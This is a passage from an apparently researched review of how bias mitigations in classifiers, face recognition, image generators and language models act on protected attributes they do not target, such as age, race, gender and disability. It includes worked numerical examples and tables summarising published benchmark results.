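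Most of the change comes from treating younger applicants worse. The expected number of qualified older people hired rises only from 36 to 37.5, while the number of qualified younger people hired falls from 32 to 25. A firm with a numerical score for each applicant can usually do better, because it can lower the cut-off for older applicants instead of choosing among them at random. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity then needs just one fixed cut-off per group, though equalized odds may still need randomness. The group that the model predicts least accurately limits what the firm can achieve, and Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to build better predictors for every group.

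The method is attribute-aware, so the firm must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. The firm must also know how groups, scores and true outcomes are related in the population. Hardt and colleagues assume this relationship is known exactly and set sampling error aside, arguing that a reasonably balanced dataset allows very accurate estimates. This assumption is realistic for sex in a large bank's loan records, but not for a group with 50 members.

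Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on every measure that uses only decisions or scores, true outcomes and groups. In one example, a lender gets its most accurate score by combining an applicant's financial activity with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home. A second lender scores applicants by wealth, which differs between the groups but is all that affects repayment in this example. The first lender seems to be profiling people, while the second is using something directly relevant. They choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same statistical relationship in both cases, so any such measure must give both lenders the same result. These measures can't distinguish the lenders because they ignore causes, which is also why they work on any axis.

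### Guarantees for many groups at once

Parity on race and on gender can hide a gap between combined groups, as the earlier example of Black women's hiring rates showed. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, take the extreme case, a classifier that accepts Black men and white women and nobody else. Their remedy is to set a limit for every group in a large collection, such as all combinations of several attributes:

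(group's share of the population) × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

With γ = 0.01, the rate for a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the difference can be 50 points, so if the overall rate is 50%, the system can reject all of the group's members and still meet the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues include the group's share because nobody can estimate rates for tiny groups precisely. But this makes the guarantee much weaker on some axes than on others. At this γ, it allows a gap of about 34 points for American Indians and Alaska Natives, who make up roughly 3% of the United States population.

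The guarantee can't cover every conceivable group, since the people a model gets wrong are themselves a group. The rules that define the groups have to be simple relative to the amount of data. Even then, Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, though ordinary machine learning techniques often manage it in practice. Their algorithm sets a Learner, which looks for an accurate model, against an Auditor, which looks for the group with the largest violation. It roughly equalised false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common mitigations often achieve parity on single axes while leaving substantial gaps between combined groups, which makes such checks useful in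 practice.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) offers a similar guarantee for predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan do repay it. It is multicalibrated if this holds within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and needn't involve protected attributes.

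The guarantee has two main conditions. A fairly simple computation must be able to identify each group's members from the data, so a group that can't be identified this way gets no protection. Each group must also make up a minimum share of the population. In the simplest version of the proof, halving this share multiplies the bound on the number of training examples by 64, although Hébert-Johnson and colleagues go on to improve the bound. The guarantee covers only errors that arise in learning from the data. If doctors underdiagnose a condition in one group, a multicalibrated model trained on their diagnoses will reproduce the low diagnosis rate and underestimate how common the condition is in that group.

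Multicalibration and equalized odds generally can't both hold. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the sunny days in the first city had an 80% rain forecast and those in the second had 20%, which violates equalized odds. Either guarantee can be applied to any attribute, but someone has to choose between them, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether the same choice suits both race and disability.

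### Methods that need no group labels

Some methods don't use group labels. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses services such as speech recognition, where people with minority accents get worse results and stop using the service, leaving even less data from them to train the next version. Its method trains a model to do well on the worst mixture of cases within a fixed distance of the real data, which in effect gives more weight to cases with large errors.

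If a group makes up a share α of users, its average error can't exceed the worst-case error at a distance of (1/α − 1)². The distance is 1 for a group that makes up half of all users, 16 for a 20% group, and 361 for a 5% group. Protecting a small group therefore means preparing for far more extreme mixtures, and the developer has to decide in advance how small a group to protect. The bound is tighter when errors vary more between groups than within them. Disabled people may well get a looser guarantee because a speech recogniser might fail often for someone who stutters and work perfectly for someone who uses a wheelchair.

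Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model to find the kinds of cases where the first does badly and give them more weight. The second model uses only outcomes and unprotected features, so the method works only if these features reveal where the problems are. It improved predictions for the worst-off protected group in several datasets. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) has an algorithm learn its own groups, and proves that using them can be at least as good, on the method's own objective, as dividing people by the real attribute.

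The worst-off cases aren't necessarily members of a disadvantaged community. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, warn that they may mostly be people whom the model happened to misclassify, and that focusing on them can make a model very sensitive to outliers. These methods also tend not to aim for parity in decisions. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, note that methods for missing demographic labels generally try to improve performance for the unknown groups that do worst. A model could predict a biased employer's past decisions equally well for everyone and still repeat the bias. Checking whether such a method helped disabled people also requires knowing who is disabled.

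### Closing one gap without the other

None of these results shows that closing a gap on one axis will close it on another, and a small example proves that no such general theorem is possible. A company has 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and gender. It selects 60% of the white men, 40% of the white women, 40% of the Black men and 20% of the Black women. The race gap and the gender gap are both 20 percentage points. The company can close the race gap in several ways without changing the selection rates for white applicants.

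| Change | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Select more Black men | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| Select more of both | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 20 |
| Select more Black women | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The race gap closes whenever the rates for Black men and Black women add to 100%. The gender gap is then the rate for Black men minus 40 points, so it can be anything from 40 points in women's favour to 60 points in men's. In the earlier hiring example, correcting for race widened the age gap because the two axes overlapped among the applicants. Here race and gender don't overlap at all, and the effect on the gender gap depends entirely on which Black applicants benefit. An algorithm that uses only the race gap to compare outcomes would rate the last row no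 better than the second. Experiments are needed to show what real mitigations do.

Even in the last row, the company treats the groups unequally, selecting 60% of white men and Black women but only 40% of white women and Black men. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) describes a measure that would detect this by subtracting the lowest selection rate of any combined group from the highest.

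### Labels that someone has to know

Except for the methods designed to work without group labels, these techniques treat each person's recorded group as fact. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare ways of obtaining those labels. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels, but many don't answer. Having someone else assign labels, for example from photographs, gives a more complete dataset with more mistakes, and some characteristics can't be determined this way at all, such as sexuality from a picture of a face. Statistical inference is cheap and works on a large scale, but it introduces its own biases.

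Race in the United States is unusually well suited to inference. A common method estimates it from a person's surname and address, and Wang notes that techniques exist for quantifying the error. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 30%, and the method misclassifies a random 20% of each group as the other. The measured rates will be 46% and 34%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12. An auditor who knows the error rate can divide 12 by 0.6 to recover the true gap. Real errors are rarely this random, since a method that uses addresses will do worse in mixed neighbourhoods, whose residents may also have different incomes from people elsewhere. Wang, Yin and colleagues point out that a poor proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

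Nothing comparable exists for sexual orientation or many disabilities, so researchers have to rely on disclosure, which people may have good reasons to avoid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are disabled and half of them disclose it. The firm selects 30% of all disabled applicants and 50% of the others, a gap of 20 points. If selection rates are the same whether or not disabled applicants disclose, the recorded gap will be about 19 points, close to the true one. But if the firm selects 20% of the disabled applicants who disclose and 40% of those who don't, the recorded gap will be more than 29 points. If those two rates are reversed, it will be about 8 points. The auditor can't correct for this without knowing something about the disabled applicants who didn't disclose. A mitigation that sets a separate cut-off for disabled applicants would also miss those 50 people, even if the gap were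 measured accurately.

A date of birth is enough to update an age label, but race labels can change because the categories themselves change. Wang gives the example of the official American category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, which was split in two in 1997, so older and newer records may not match. "Race" in a dataset may also mean how people identify themselves, what they look like or how an observer classified them. The officer's impression might be the right measure for a study of police stops, whereas people's own answers would be better for a study of family history.

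### People outside a two-way split

The equalized odds method with two groups gives a rule for each group but none for anyone else. If a system has cut-offs for Black and white people, a multiracial applicant could reasonably get either one or a separate cut-off, depending on the system's purpose. The cut-off for Black applicants makes sense if the concern is discrimination by people who see the applicant as Black. In a system with cut-offs for men and women, using either one would misclassify a non-binary applicant, who is by definition neither. A third cut-off avoids this, but estimating it requires data on a very small group.

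The leftover category can also consist mostly of one real group. Wang cites research showing that 97% of people in the "some other race" category in 2000 were Hispanic. A split between disabled and non-disabled people leaves nobody out, but it groups together people with very different needs. If a timed typing test underestimates applicants with tremors but is accurate for deaf applicants, a single adjustment for disabled people will be too small for applicants with tremors and unnecessary for deaf applicants.

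### Where to cut age

An auditor can group people by age in many ways. *Fair Enough?* (2023) discusses whether to treat each year as a group, use a few broad bands or divide the data into equal parts, and notes that the choice can significantly change the result. Suppose a company has equal numbers of applicants in their twenties, thirties, forties, fifties and sixties, and selects 40%, 40%, 45%, 36% and 18% of them respectively.

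| Cut-off age | Selected below cut-off | Selected at or above cut-off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 35% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 42% | 27% | 0.65 |
| 60 | 40% | 18% | 0.45 |

The American four-fifths rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the company passes with a cut-off of 40 and fails badly with one of 60. The cut-off of 40 puts people in their forties, whom the company favours most, in the same group as people in their sixties. With that cut-off, the company could also close the gap completely by selecting 66% of applicants in their forties and changing nothing for anyone older.

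Researchers use a wide range of age cut-offs. *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021) divides people at 45, and *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) at 50. Wang criticises a test for language models that compares people above and below 60, and thinks the legal threshold of 40 would be better grounded. A cut-off of 40 is sensible for checking compliance with employment law, but in the example above it would hide most of the disadvantage.

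Using more age bands helps, particularly when the youngest and oldest people both fare badly. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) divided 7,214 criminal justice records into people under 25, from 25 to 45 and over 45. Predictions for the middle group were generally fair. The youngest group did noticeably worse on false positives, and the oldest did worse on both false positives and equal opportunity. Any single cut-off would have combined the middle group with one of the others.

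### Measures that keep age as a number

An auditor can also assess a numeric attribute such as age without cut-offs, because Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalized odds covers continuous attributes. Their procedure for achieving it, however, covers only separate groups. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, say that common group measures work only for a single attribute with two values, which would rule out age as a number and race with several categories. That limit applies to the usual subtraction formulas but not to the underlying ideas.

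Fairness across a continuous attribute, such as age, is hard to report as a number. *fairret* (2023) points out that a continuous attribute provides no other group to compare with, and proposes comparing a statistic for the attribute with the overall figure. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical curve, to see whether a medical model's error rates rise or fall with age. A score of zero means there is no steady trend. The score is easy to interpret, but it can miss a system that works badly for both the youngest and the oldest people.

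A more general measure is the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation. Ordinary correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. HGR is the highest correlation that can be reached by transforming the two quantities in any way. As *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, it is zero only if the two are independent, and it works for continuous and discrete data. In the company above, the ordinary correlation between an applicant's decade and selection is −0.14, and HGR is 0.19. If the selection rates were 20%, 40%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the ordinary correlation would be zero, but HGR would be 0.31.

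Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, find HGR hard to interpret and unreliable in finite samples, and propose alternatives that let the user specify which kinds of dependence to allow. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adds that there is no known way to estimate HGR accurately for continuous attributes. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) objects that a single figure doesn't show who is worse off, and looks for informative groups in the data instead. An algorithm needs a numerical measure to minimise, but for most audits a plain chart of selection rates by age is probably more useful than any of these numbers.

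A mitigation can use age as a number even if the final report groups ages into bands. *Fair Forests* (2017) trained models to be fair either at one age cut-off or across all ages. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the two versions performed equally well when tested at the original cut-off. Race can also be continuous. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) notes that social scientists often treat race as a percentage of an area's population, for example when studying traffic citations.

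### Small groups

If a system selects 30% of a group in the long run, the selection rate in a sample of n people has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). This is 0.65 percentage points for 5,000 people and 6.5 points for 50. The margin of error on the gap between two groups of these sizes is about 13 points either way, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. Equal opportunity difference is less certain because it uses only the qualified members of each group. If half of the 50 are qualified, the standard error rises to about 9 points.

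Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 525 people. A company could find that many women among 1,050 typical applicants, but it would need 52,500 applicants to find as many members of a group that makes up 1% of the pool.

Combining axes makes the problem worse. Duong and Conrad warn that measures summarising the gaps between many small groups are biased upwards. Suppose a perfectly fair system selects 30% of everyone, and an auditor checks ten groups of 50 people. The highest and lowest rates will differ by about 20 points on average, just by chance. The auditor therefore can't directly compare the maximum gap across ten combinations of race, age and disability with the gap between men and women.

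Mitigations can turn this noise into real differences in treatment. If the fair system happens to select 12 of the 50 people in one group, or 24%, reweighing will count each of those 12 about 1.25 times when training the next model, to correct a bias that doesn't exist. Leaving small groups out avoids this, but then nobody learns how the system treats them. New York City lets auditors of hiring tools exclude any category with less than 2% of the data, which could be as many as 99 people in an audit of 5,000 applicants. Wang suggests adding qualitative evidence to the figures when a group is too small for reliable statistics.

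## Classifiers and image models corrected for one attribute and tested on another

Closing a race gap can widen or narrow a gender gap, depending on who benefits, so researchers need experiments to learn how a mitigation affects attributes it doesn't target. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, ran such experiments with 11 mitigations and five standard datasets. Four datasets record sex and race, and the fifth records sex and age. For each dataset, they trained four types of model, corrected them for one attribute and calculated statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds differences for the other. They repeated every experiment 20 times with different random splits into training and test data.

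This design combines ten pairs of dataset and target attribute, four types of model and three measures, giving 120 scenarios per mitigation. On average, the gap on the untargeted attribute grew in 57.5% of those scenarios.

### Separating harm from random drift

That figure is close to what we would expect if mitigations only changed the untargeted gap at random. Retraining a model on altered data changes some of its decisions, and a random change should widen a gap about half the time. The expected share is slightly above half because Chen and colleagues measure gaps as absolute values. A 1-point gap in men's favour grows if a change adds to it, and also if a change reverses it into a 2-point gap in women's favour.

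The differences between methods are much more informative.

| Mitigation | How it works | Untargeted gap grew | Grew with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic people to balance groups and outcomes | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions near the cut-off | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Optimises a fairness measure during training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
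| Prejudice remover | Penalises the attribute's influence during training | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a model that looks for the attribute | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Disparate impact remover | Adjusts features but keeps rankings within groups | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| FairMask | Replaces the recorded attribute with a predicted one | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighing | Changes how much each training record counts | 49.2% | 2.5% |
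| Calibrated equalized odds | Changes some outputs, using calibrated scores | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| MAAT | Combines models trained for accuracy and for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some outputs to equalise error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |

If a method had no systematic effect and the scenarios were independent, its figure in the third column would usually fall between 41% and 59%. Three methods are in that range, five are above it and three are below it. The scenarios share datasets and models, so the real range is wider, but probably not wide enough to include both 22.5% and 88.3%.

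The last column is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues call an effect large if it is statistically significant and passes a threshold on Cliff's delta, which measures how consistently one set of results exceeds another. At their threshold, a randomly chosen run with the mitigation has a bigger gap than a randomly chosen run without it about 71% of the time. With 20 independent runs on each side, chance would produce a large increase in roughly 1% of scenarios. The average across the 11 methods was 29.1%, and the top five methods in the table account for nearly nine tenths of these increases. Because "large" describes how reliably the gap grew rather than by how much, a gap that grew from 2.0 to 2.3 points in almost every run would count.

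### How a correction for gender can widen a race gap

Reject option classification can cause this harm. Near the cut-off, it gives favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the privileged group. Chen and colleagues point out that white women and non-white men are especially likely to be near the cut-off, because each group is privileged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other.

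Suppose a model considers 100 people in each of four groups, and currently selects half of those near the cut-off. The figures are invented.

| Group | Selected before | Near the cut-off | Selected after correcting for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 70 | 10 | 65 |
| White women | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| Black men | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| Black women | 30 | 10 | 35 |

The correction selects every woman near the cut-off and rejects every man. This closes the 20-point gender gap, with men and women both selected at a rate of 50%. But the race gap has grown from 20 points to 30, because most of the places went from Black men to white women.

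Fair-SMOTE, by contrast, generates synthetic records until the groups on one attribute are balanced, and these records can leave the data less balanced on another. Chen and colleagues offer these explanations for their results but did not test them separately.

Much of the harm seems avoidable if the method can target both attributes together. When Chen and colleagues did this, reweighing reduced the largest gap between combined groups, such as white men and non-white women, in 90.0% of scenarios. FairMask reduced it in 93.3% and MAAT in 98.3%, but reject option classification did so in only 6.7%. Reweighing cut the three measures by 20% to 26% on average, so most of the gap remained. Accuracy fell by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% when only one attribute was targeted. The loss in F1-score, calculated here to give the rarer outcome equal weight, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%.

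### Does overlap between attributes predict the harm?

Chen and colleagues expected that correcting for one attribute would be less likely to widen the gap on another when the same people tended to be privileged on both. For example, if every man in a dataset were white and every woman Black, correcting for sex would also correct for race. The researchers measured this overlap in each dataset and found that the gap on the untargeted attribute tended to grow less often where the overlap was greater (correlation −0.64).

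The correlation rests on ten tasks, but these come from only five datasets, each counted once for each of its two target attributes. Averaging the two tasks in each dataset weakens the correlation to −0.5, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would give one at least that strong about 45% of the time. Two of the datasets are also successive years of the same American medical survey. The overlap is almost identical in both years (−0.015 and −0.016), yet the gap for the untargeted attribute grew in 69% of scenarios for one year and 50% for the other. The hypothesis is sensible, but these datasets are a poor test of it because the overlap ranges only from −0.07 to 0.10.

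The dataset of credit card customers had the highest rates of harm. It also has the most negative overlap and is the only dataset that includes age. The age gap grew in 84.1% of scenarios when methods targeted sex, and the sex gap grew in 76.5% when they targeted age. One dataset is not enough to tell whether the cause is age, the overlap or something peculiar to these customers.

### Newer methods with smaller side effects

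Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, used the same five datasets to test seven mitigations on six types of model. Two of the mitigations were versions of their own method, correlation tuning. They report negative side effects of "no more than 5%" for five of the seven. This figure is the average percentage change in the size of the untargeted gap, not a share of cases like Chen and colleagues' 57.5%.

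| Method | Targeted equal opportunity difference | Untargeted statistical parity difference | Untargeted average odds difference | Untargeted equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGenerate | −43.4% | +110.5% | +95.5% | +37.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | −29.3% | +97.2% | +92.7% | +49.6% |
| FairMask | −41.3% | −0.8% | +3.5% | +2.6% |
| MirrorFair | −42.0% | −1.5% | −1.0% | −3.9% |
| LTDD | −3.1% | −1.5% | −0.2% | −0.9% |
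| Correlation tuning, fixed | −40.6% | −0.9% | +0.1% | −0.2% |
| Correlation tuning, optimised | −51.0% | −0.4% | +0.3% | +0.1% |

An average near zero can hide a lot of harm. If a method increased the untargeted gap by 40% on half the tasks and reduced it by 40% on the rest, its entry would be zero. Such cancellation may partly explain FairMask's small averages here, since Chen and colleagues found that it widened the untargeted gap in exactly half of their scenarios, 18.3% of them with a large effect. Percentages can also make small changes look large. Some of the original gaps are only 2 or 3 points, so doubling one adds only that much.

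The two studies agree that Fair-SMOTE did widespread damage. FairGenerate, which also adds artificial records, performed similarly. Each artificial record includes a sex, a race and every other feature, so adding thousands of them can disturb any pattern in the data.

Correlation tuning changes only the column that records group membership. It relabels some privileged-group members who had the favourable outcome as members of the disadvantaged group, until group and outcome are no longer correlated. In the earlier hiring example, relabelling 17 of the 60 hired white applicants as Black brings both groups' hiring rates to about 42%. Everyone keeps their recorded age, so the 4-point age gap in the training data is unchanged, whereas reweighing by race doubled it.

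However, the relabelling puts false information about people's race into the training data, and Xiao and colleagues advise using that data only for training. The relabelling also has no effect on a model that doesn't take race as an input. FairMask and MirrorFair also alter the recorded attribute, which may be why their average side effects are small too.

The studies also differ on the favourable outcome in the credit card data, which Chen and colleagues list as defaulting on a payment and Xiao and colleagues list as not defaulting. If both followed their own descriptions, one study's equal opportunity difference compares age groups among people who defaulted, and the other's compares them among people who paid. The credit card data is the only dataset in either benchmark that could show how correcting for another attribute affects fairness across age groups.

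### Face recognition designs selected for gender fairness

In some experiments, improving fairness on one attribute also improved it on others. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues automatically searched combinations of neural network architecture (the arrangement of layers) and training settings for face recognition models with few errors overall and similar performance for men and women. They then tested the selected models on one dataset with race labels and another with ages.

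The selected models did better than conventional ones on all five fairness measures for race. For age, Dooley and colleagues split people into four bands (1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–110) and measured the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served bands. Among models trained on one large collection of faces, the selected design had 80.0% accuracy and a gap of 18.8 points. Three conventional designs had accuracies of 59% to 72% and gaps of 21 to 29 points.

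The large gain in accuracy makes the smaller gap between age groups hard to interpret. The search optimized for accuracy and gender fairness together, so better overall recognition may have helped the age groups on which conventional models performed worst. A search for accuracy alone would have been a useful comparison.

Results from three models selected on a second collection of faces suggest that gender fairness doesn't reliably predict age fairness. Two of the models had similar gender disparities in the original tests and nearly the same accuracy on the age dataset, 80.2% and 80.4%, but their age gaps were 19.6 and 26.5 points.

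### Carrying fairness from one task to another

Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, tried to use demographic labels from one task to make a model fairer on another. They trained the model on two text classification tasks at once, with a shared encoder (the part of the network that turns text into numbers) and a penalty for unequal error rates between groups on the task with demographic labels. They hoped the penalty would change the encoder in ways that also made the model fairer on the second task.

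In one set of experiments, the second task was to classify the sentiment of tweets by Black and white Americans, with race inferred from dialect and location. The fairness score in the table is zero if both groups get each prediction at the same rate among tweets with the same true sentiment. A score of 0.33 means one group's rate can be up to 39% higher than the other's.

| Task trained alongside the tweets | Groups in the penalty | Race score on tweets |
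|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty | 0.33 |
| None | Race, using the tweets' own labels | 0.28 |
| Detecting hate speech | Race | 0.28 |
| Sentiment of online reviews | Gender and age | 0.23 |
| Topic of online reviews | Gender and age | 0.23 |
| Predicting deaths from hospital notes | Gender | 0.25 |
| Identifying conditions from hospital notes | Gender | 0.32 |

Penalties for gender, or for gender and age, usually reduced the race gap, and three of the four did so more than a penalty for race. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training on a second task. When Aguirre and Dredze trained models on the two hospital tasks together without a penalty, the gender score for predicting deaths fell from 0.25 to 0.17. With a penalty on the other hospital task, it was 0.19. The penalty clearly helped on tweets paired with hate speech, where the score was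 0.28, compared with 0.37 for joint training alone.

The method also needs more labels than it appears to. Aguirre and Dredze used demographic labels from the second task to choose which trained model to keep. A team without those labels would have to choose by fairness on the first task, and Aguirre and Dredze warn that this may not pick the best model.

The reviews allowed a test on groups defined by both gender and age. Training with a penalty for gender on one task and a penalty for age on another gave fairer results across the four combinations of gender and age group than training on a single task with both sets of labels. The age groups were under 35 and over 45, so the test did not cover people in between.

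### Nurses, firefighters and chief executives

For image generators, fairness usually means showing a mix of people when a request doesn't specify who should appear. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) steered a generator away from terms associated with the most common group. They corrected images of nurses for gender, firefighters for ethnicity and chief executives for age, producing 200 images of each occupation with the correction and 200 without. Two people then labelled every image.

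| Occupation and target | Female, before and after | White, before and after | Young, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, gender | 99.5% → 13.0% | 77.8% → 54.5% | 71.8% → 9.8% |
| Firefighter, ethnicity | 1.3% → 0.5% | 88.5% → 11.3% | 68.5% → 26.5% |
| Chief executive, age | 0.5% → 3.5% | 94.0% → 52.8% | 1.3% → 87.5% |

Correcting images of nurses for gender also made the nurses more varied in age and ethnicity. The share of elderly nurses rose from 2.0% to 33.5%, and the share of Black nurses from 17.3% to 42.3%, though there were slightly fewer Asian and Indian nurses. The gender correction overshot, changing the nurses from almost entirely female to 87% male.

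The change in age may not be a side effect. The list of terms for the generator to avoid when drawing nurses included "young female", so the correction targeted youth as well as gender. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the model's internal representations of gender, age and ethnicity are entangled, but this experiment can't show whether entanglement or a badly chosen list caused the change.

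Gender barely changed when the correction targeted another attribute. The people shown as firefighters and chief executives were still at least 96% male after correction, even though their age and ethnicity changed a great deal. Each occupation was corrected for only one attribute, so this could reflect something about gender or about those two jobs. The age figures are also uncertain, because the two labellers agreed on the age group in only half of the uncorrected images of chief executives.

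Correcting a model for one attribute can also change things that demographic labels don't record. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prompted an image generator for a "successful man with his house". Earlier methods for correcting racial bias produced more Black and Indian men, but also changed the house, associating some racial groups with poor or run-down housing. An audit that counted only faces would have shown an improvement and missed the change in housing.

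Park and colleagues trained their correction to act mainly on the part of the image showing a person. It preserved backgrounds much better than the earlier methods and came closer to balancing gender and race. But a person's apparent age and race appear in the same part of the image, so protecting the background doesn't prevent a correction for one from changing the other. Their preservation scores measure how similar the images remain and don't check age separately.

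### Three bands for age

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a correction built for gender and race also works when rerun on age. The method acts on the numerical representation of the user's request. It uses example requests such as "a lady playing computer" to learn which parts of the representation distinguish groups, removes those parts, and then adds some controlled variation so that the people in the images don't all look neutral.

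The method calculates an average for each group, and a generated face doesn't show whether someone is 35 or 38, so Fu and colleagues divided age into young (about 18–30), middle-aged (about 31–55) and elderly (about 56 and over). The table gives their fairness scores for several methods, each applied separately to gender, race and age. Scores range from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when every group appears equally often.

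| Method | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Handwritten requests for each group | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps group words | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| TBIE, which removes directions learned from group words | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| FairImagen | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

FairImagen transferred well. Its scores for race and age are lower partly because the formula depends on the number of groups. If only one group is above its equal share, the scores correspond to that group making up 72% of images for gender, 69% for race and 73% for age, down from between 85% and 92%.

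Other methods did not transfer. Writing a separate request for each group worked best for gender and race but barely helped with age. TBIE was much weaker than counterfactual augmentation on gender but twice as good on age. A developer who looked only at the gender results could easily have chosen a method that does almost nothing for age.

As with the earlier age cut-offs, the choice of age bands affects the result. A generator gets a perfect score only if a third of the people it shows are young, a third middle-aged and a third elderly, even though the young band covers 13 years and the middle-aged band 25. A generator that showed every age from 18 to 80 equally often would score only 0.81.

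Fu and colleagues also compared ways of correcting for gender and race together. Correcting them one after the other gave a gender score of 0.11, hardly better than the 0.08 with no correction. Treating each combination, such as Asian women, as its own group gave a gender score of 0.43 and a similar race score. Adding age to this approach would triple the number of groups, from 10 (two genders times five racial groups) to 30.

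### Combinations that nobody tested

Each scenario in the tabular benchmarks involves only two attributes. Six attributes (sex, race, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation) give 30 possible pairings of one to correct and another to check. The five datasets cover four of these: sex to race, race to sex, sex to age and age to sex. They don't test how correcting for race affects older people, and a method that corrects for sex without affecting fairness by race could still harm a third group that the dataset doesn't record.

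None of the seven studies tests disability. The standard tabular datasets have no suitable attribute for it, and image researchers assign people to groups by appearance, which wouldn't identify most people with epilepsy, dyslexia or chronic pain. A company that corrects its hiring model for gender can't use these results to predict the effect on disabled applicants and would have to measure that effect itself.

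## Language models treated for one bias and tested on others

Tests for language models cover more axes than the standard tabular datasets do. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, sorted into nine categories that include age, religion and disability. Researchers can treat a model for gender bias and then test it on the other categories. So far they have found widespread harm in some cases and widespread benefit in others.

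### Erasing a gender direction

Many corrections descend from a method that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues published in 2016 for word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, describe the method and adapt it to modern language models. It starts with pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracts one vector from the other, and looks for the direction that these differences have in common. It then removes that direction from other words:

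h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the word's vector, v is the gender direction scaled to a length of 1, and h · v is how far h points along v. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "nurse" is (2, 1), then h · v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The method subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't point towards either end of the gender direction.

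The same subtraction can affect race. If the direction separating two racial groups is at a right angle to v, erasing gender doesn't change the difference between them along that direction, but if the angle is 60 degrees, it removes a quarter of that difference. This may help if the difference contributed to a stereotype or do harm if it counteracted one, and the formula doesn't determine which will happen.

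Erasing the direction associated with a bias may not remove much of that bias. Chand and colleagues cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that words with similar gender associations still cluster together after the gender direction is erased.

### Axes without a "he" and a "she"

English has many word pairs that differ in gender and almost nothing else, but few that do the same for race or religion. For example, "black" and "white" are also colours, and "church" and "mosque" differ in more than the religion of their worshippers.

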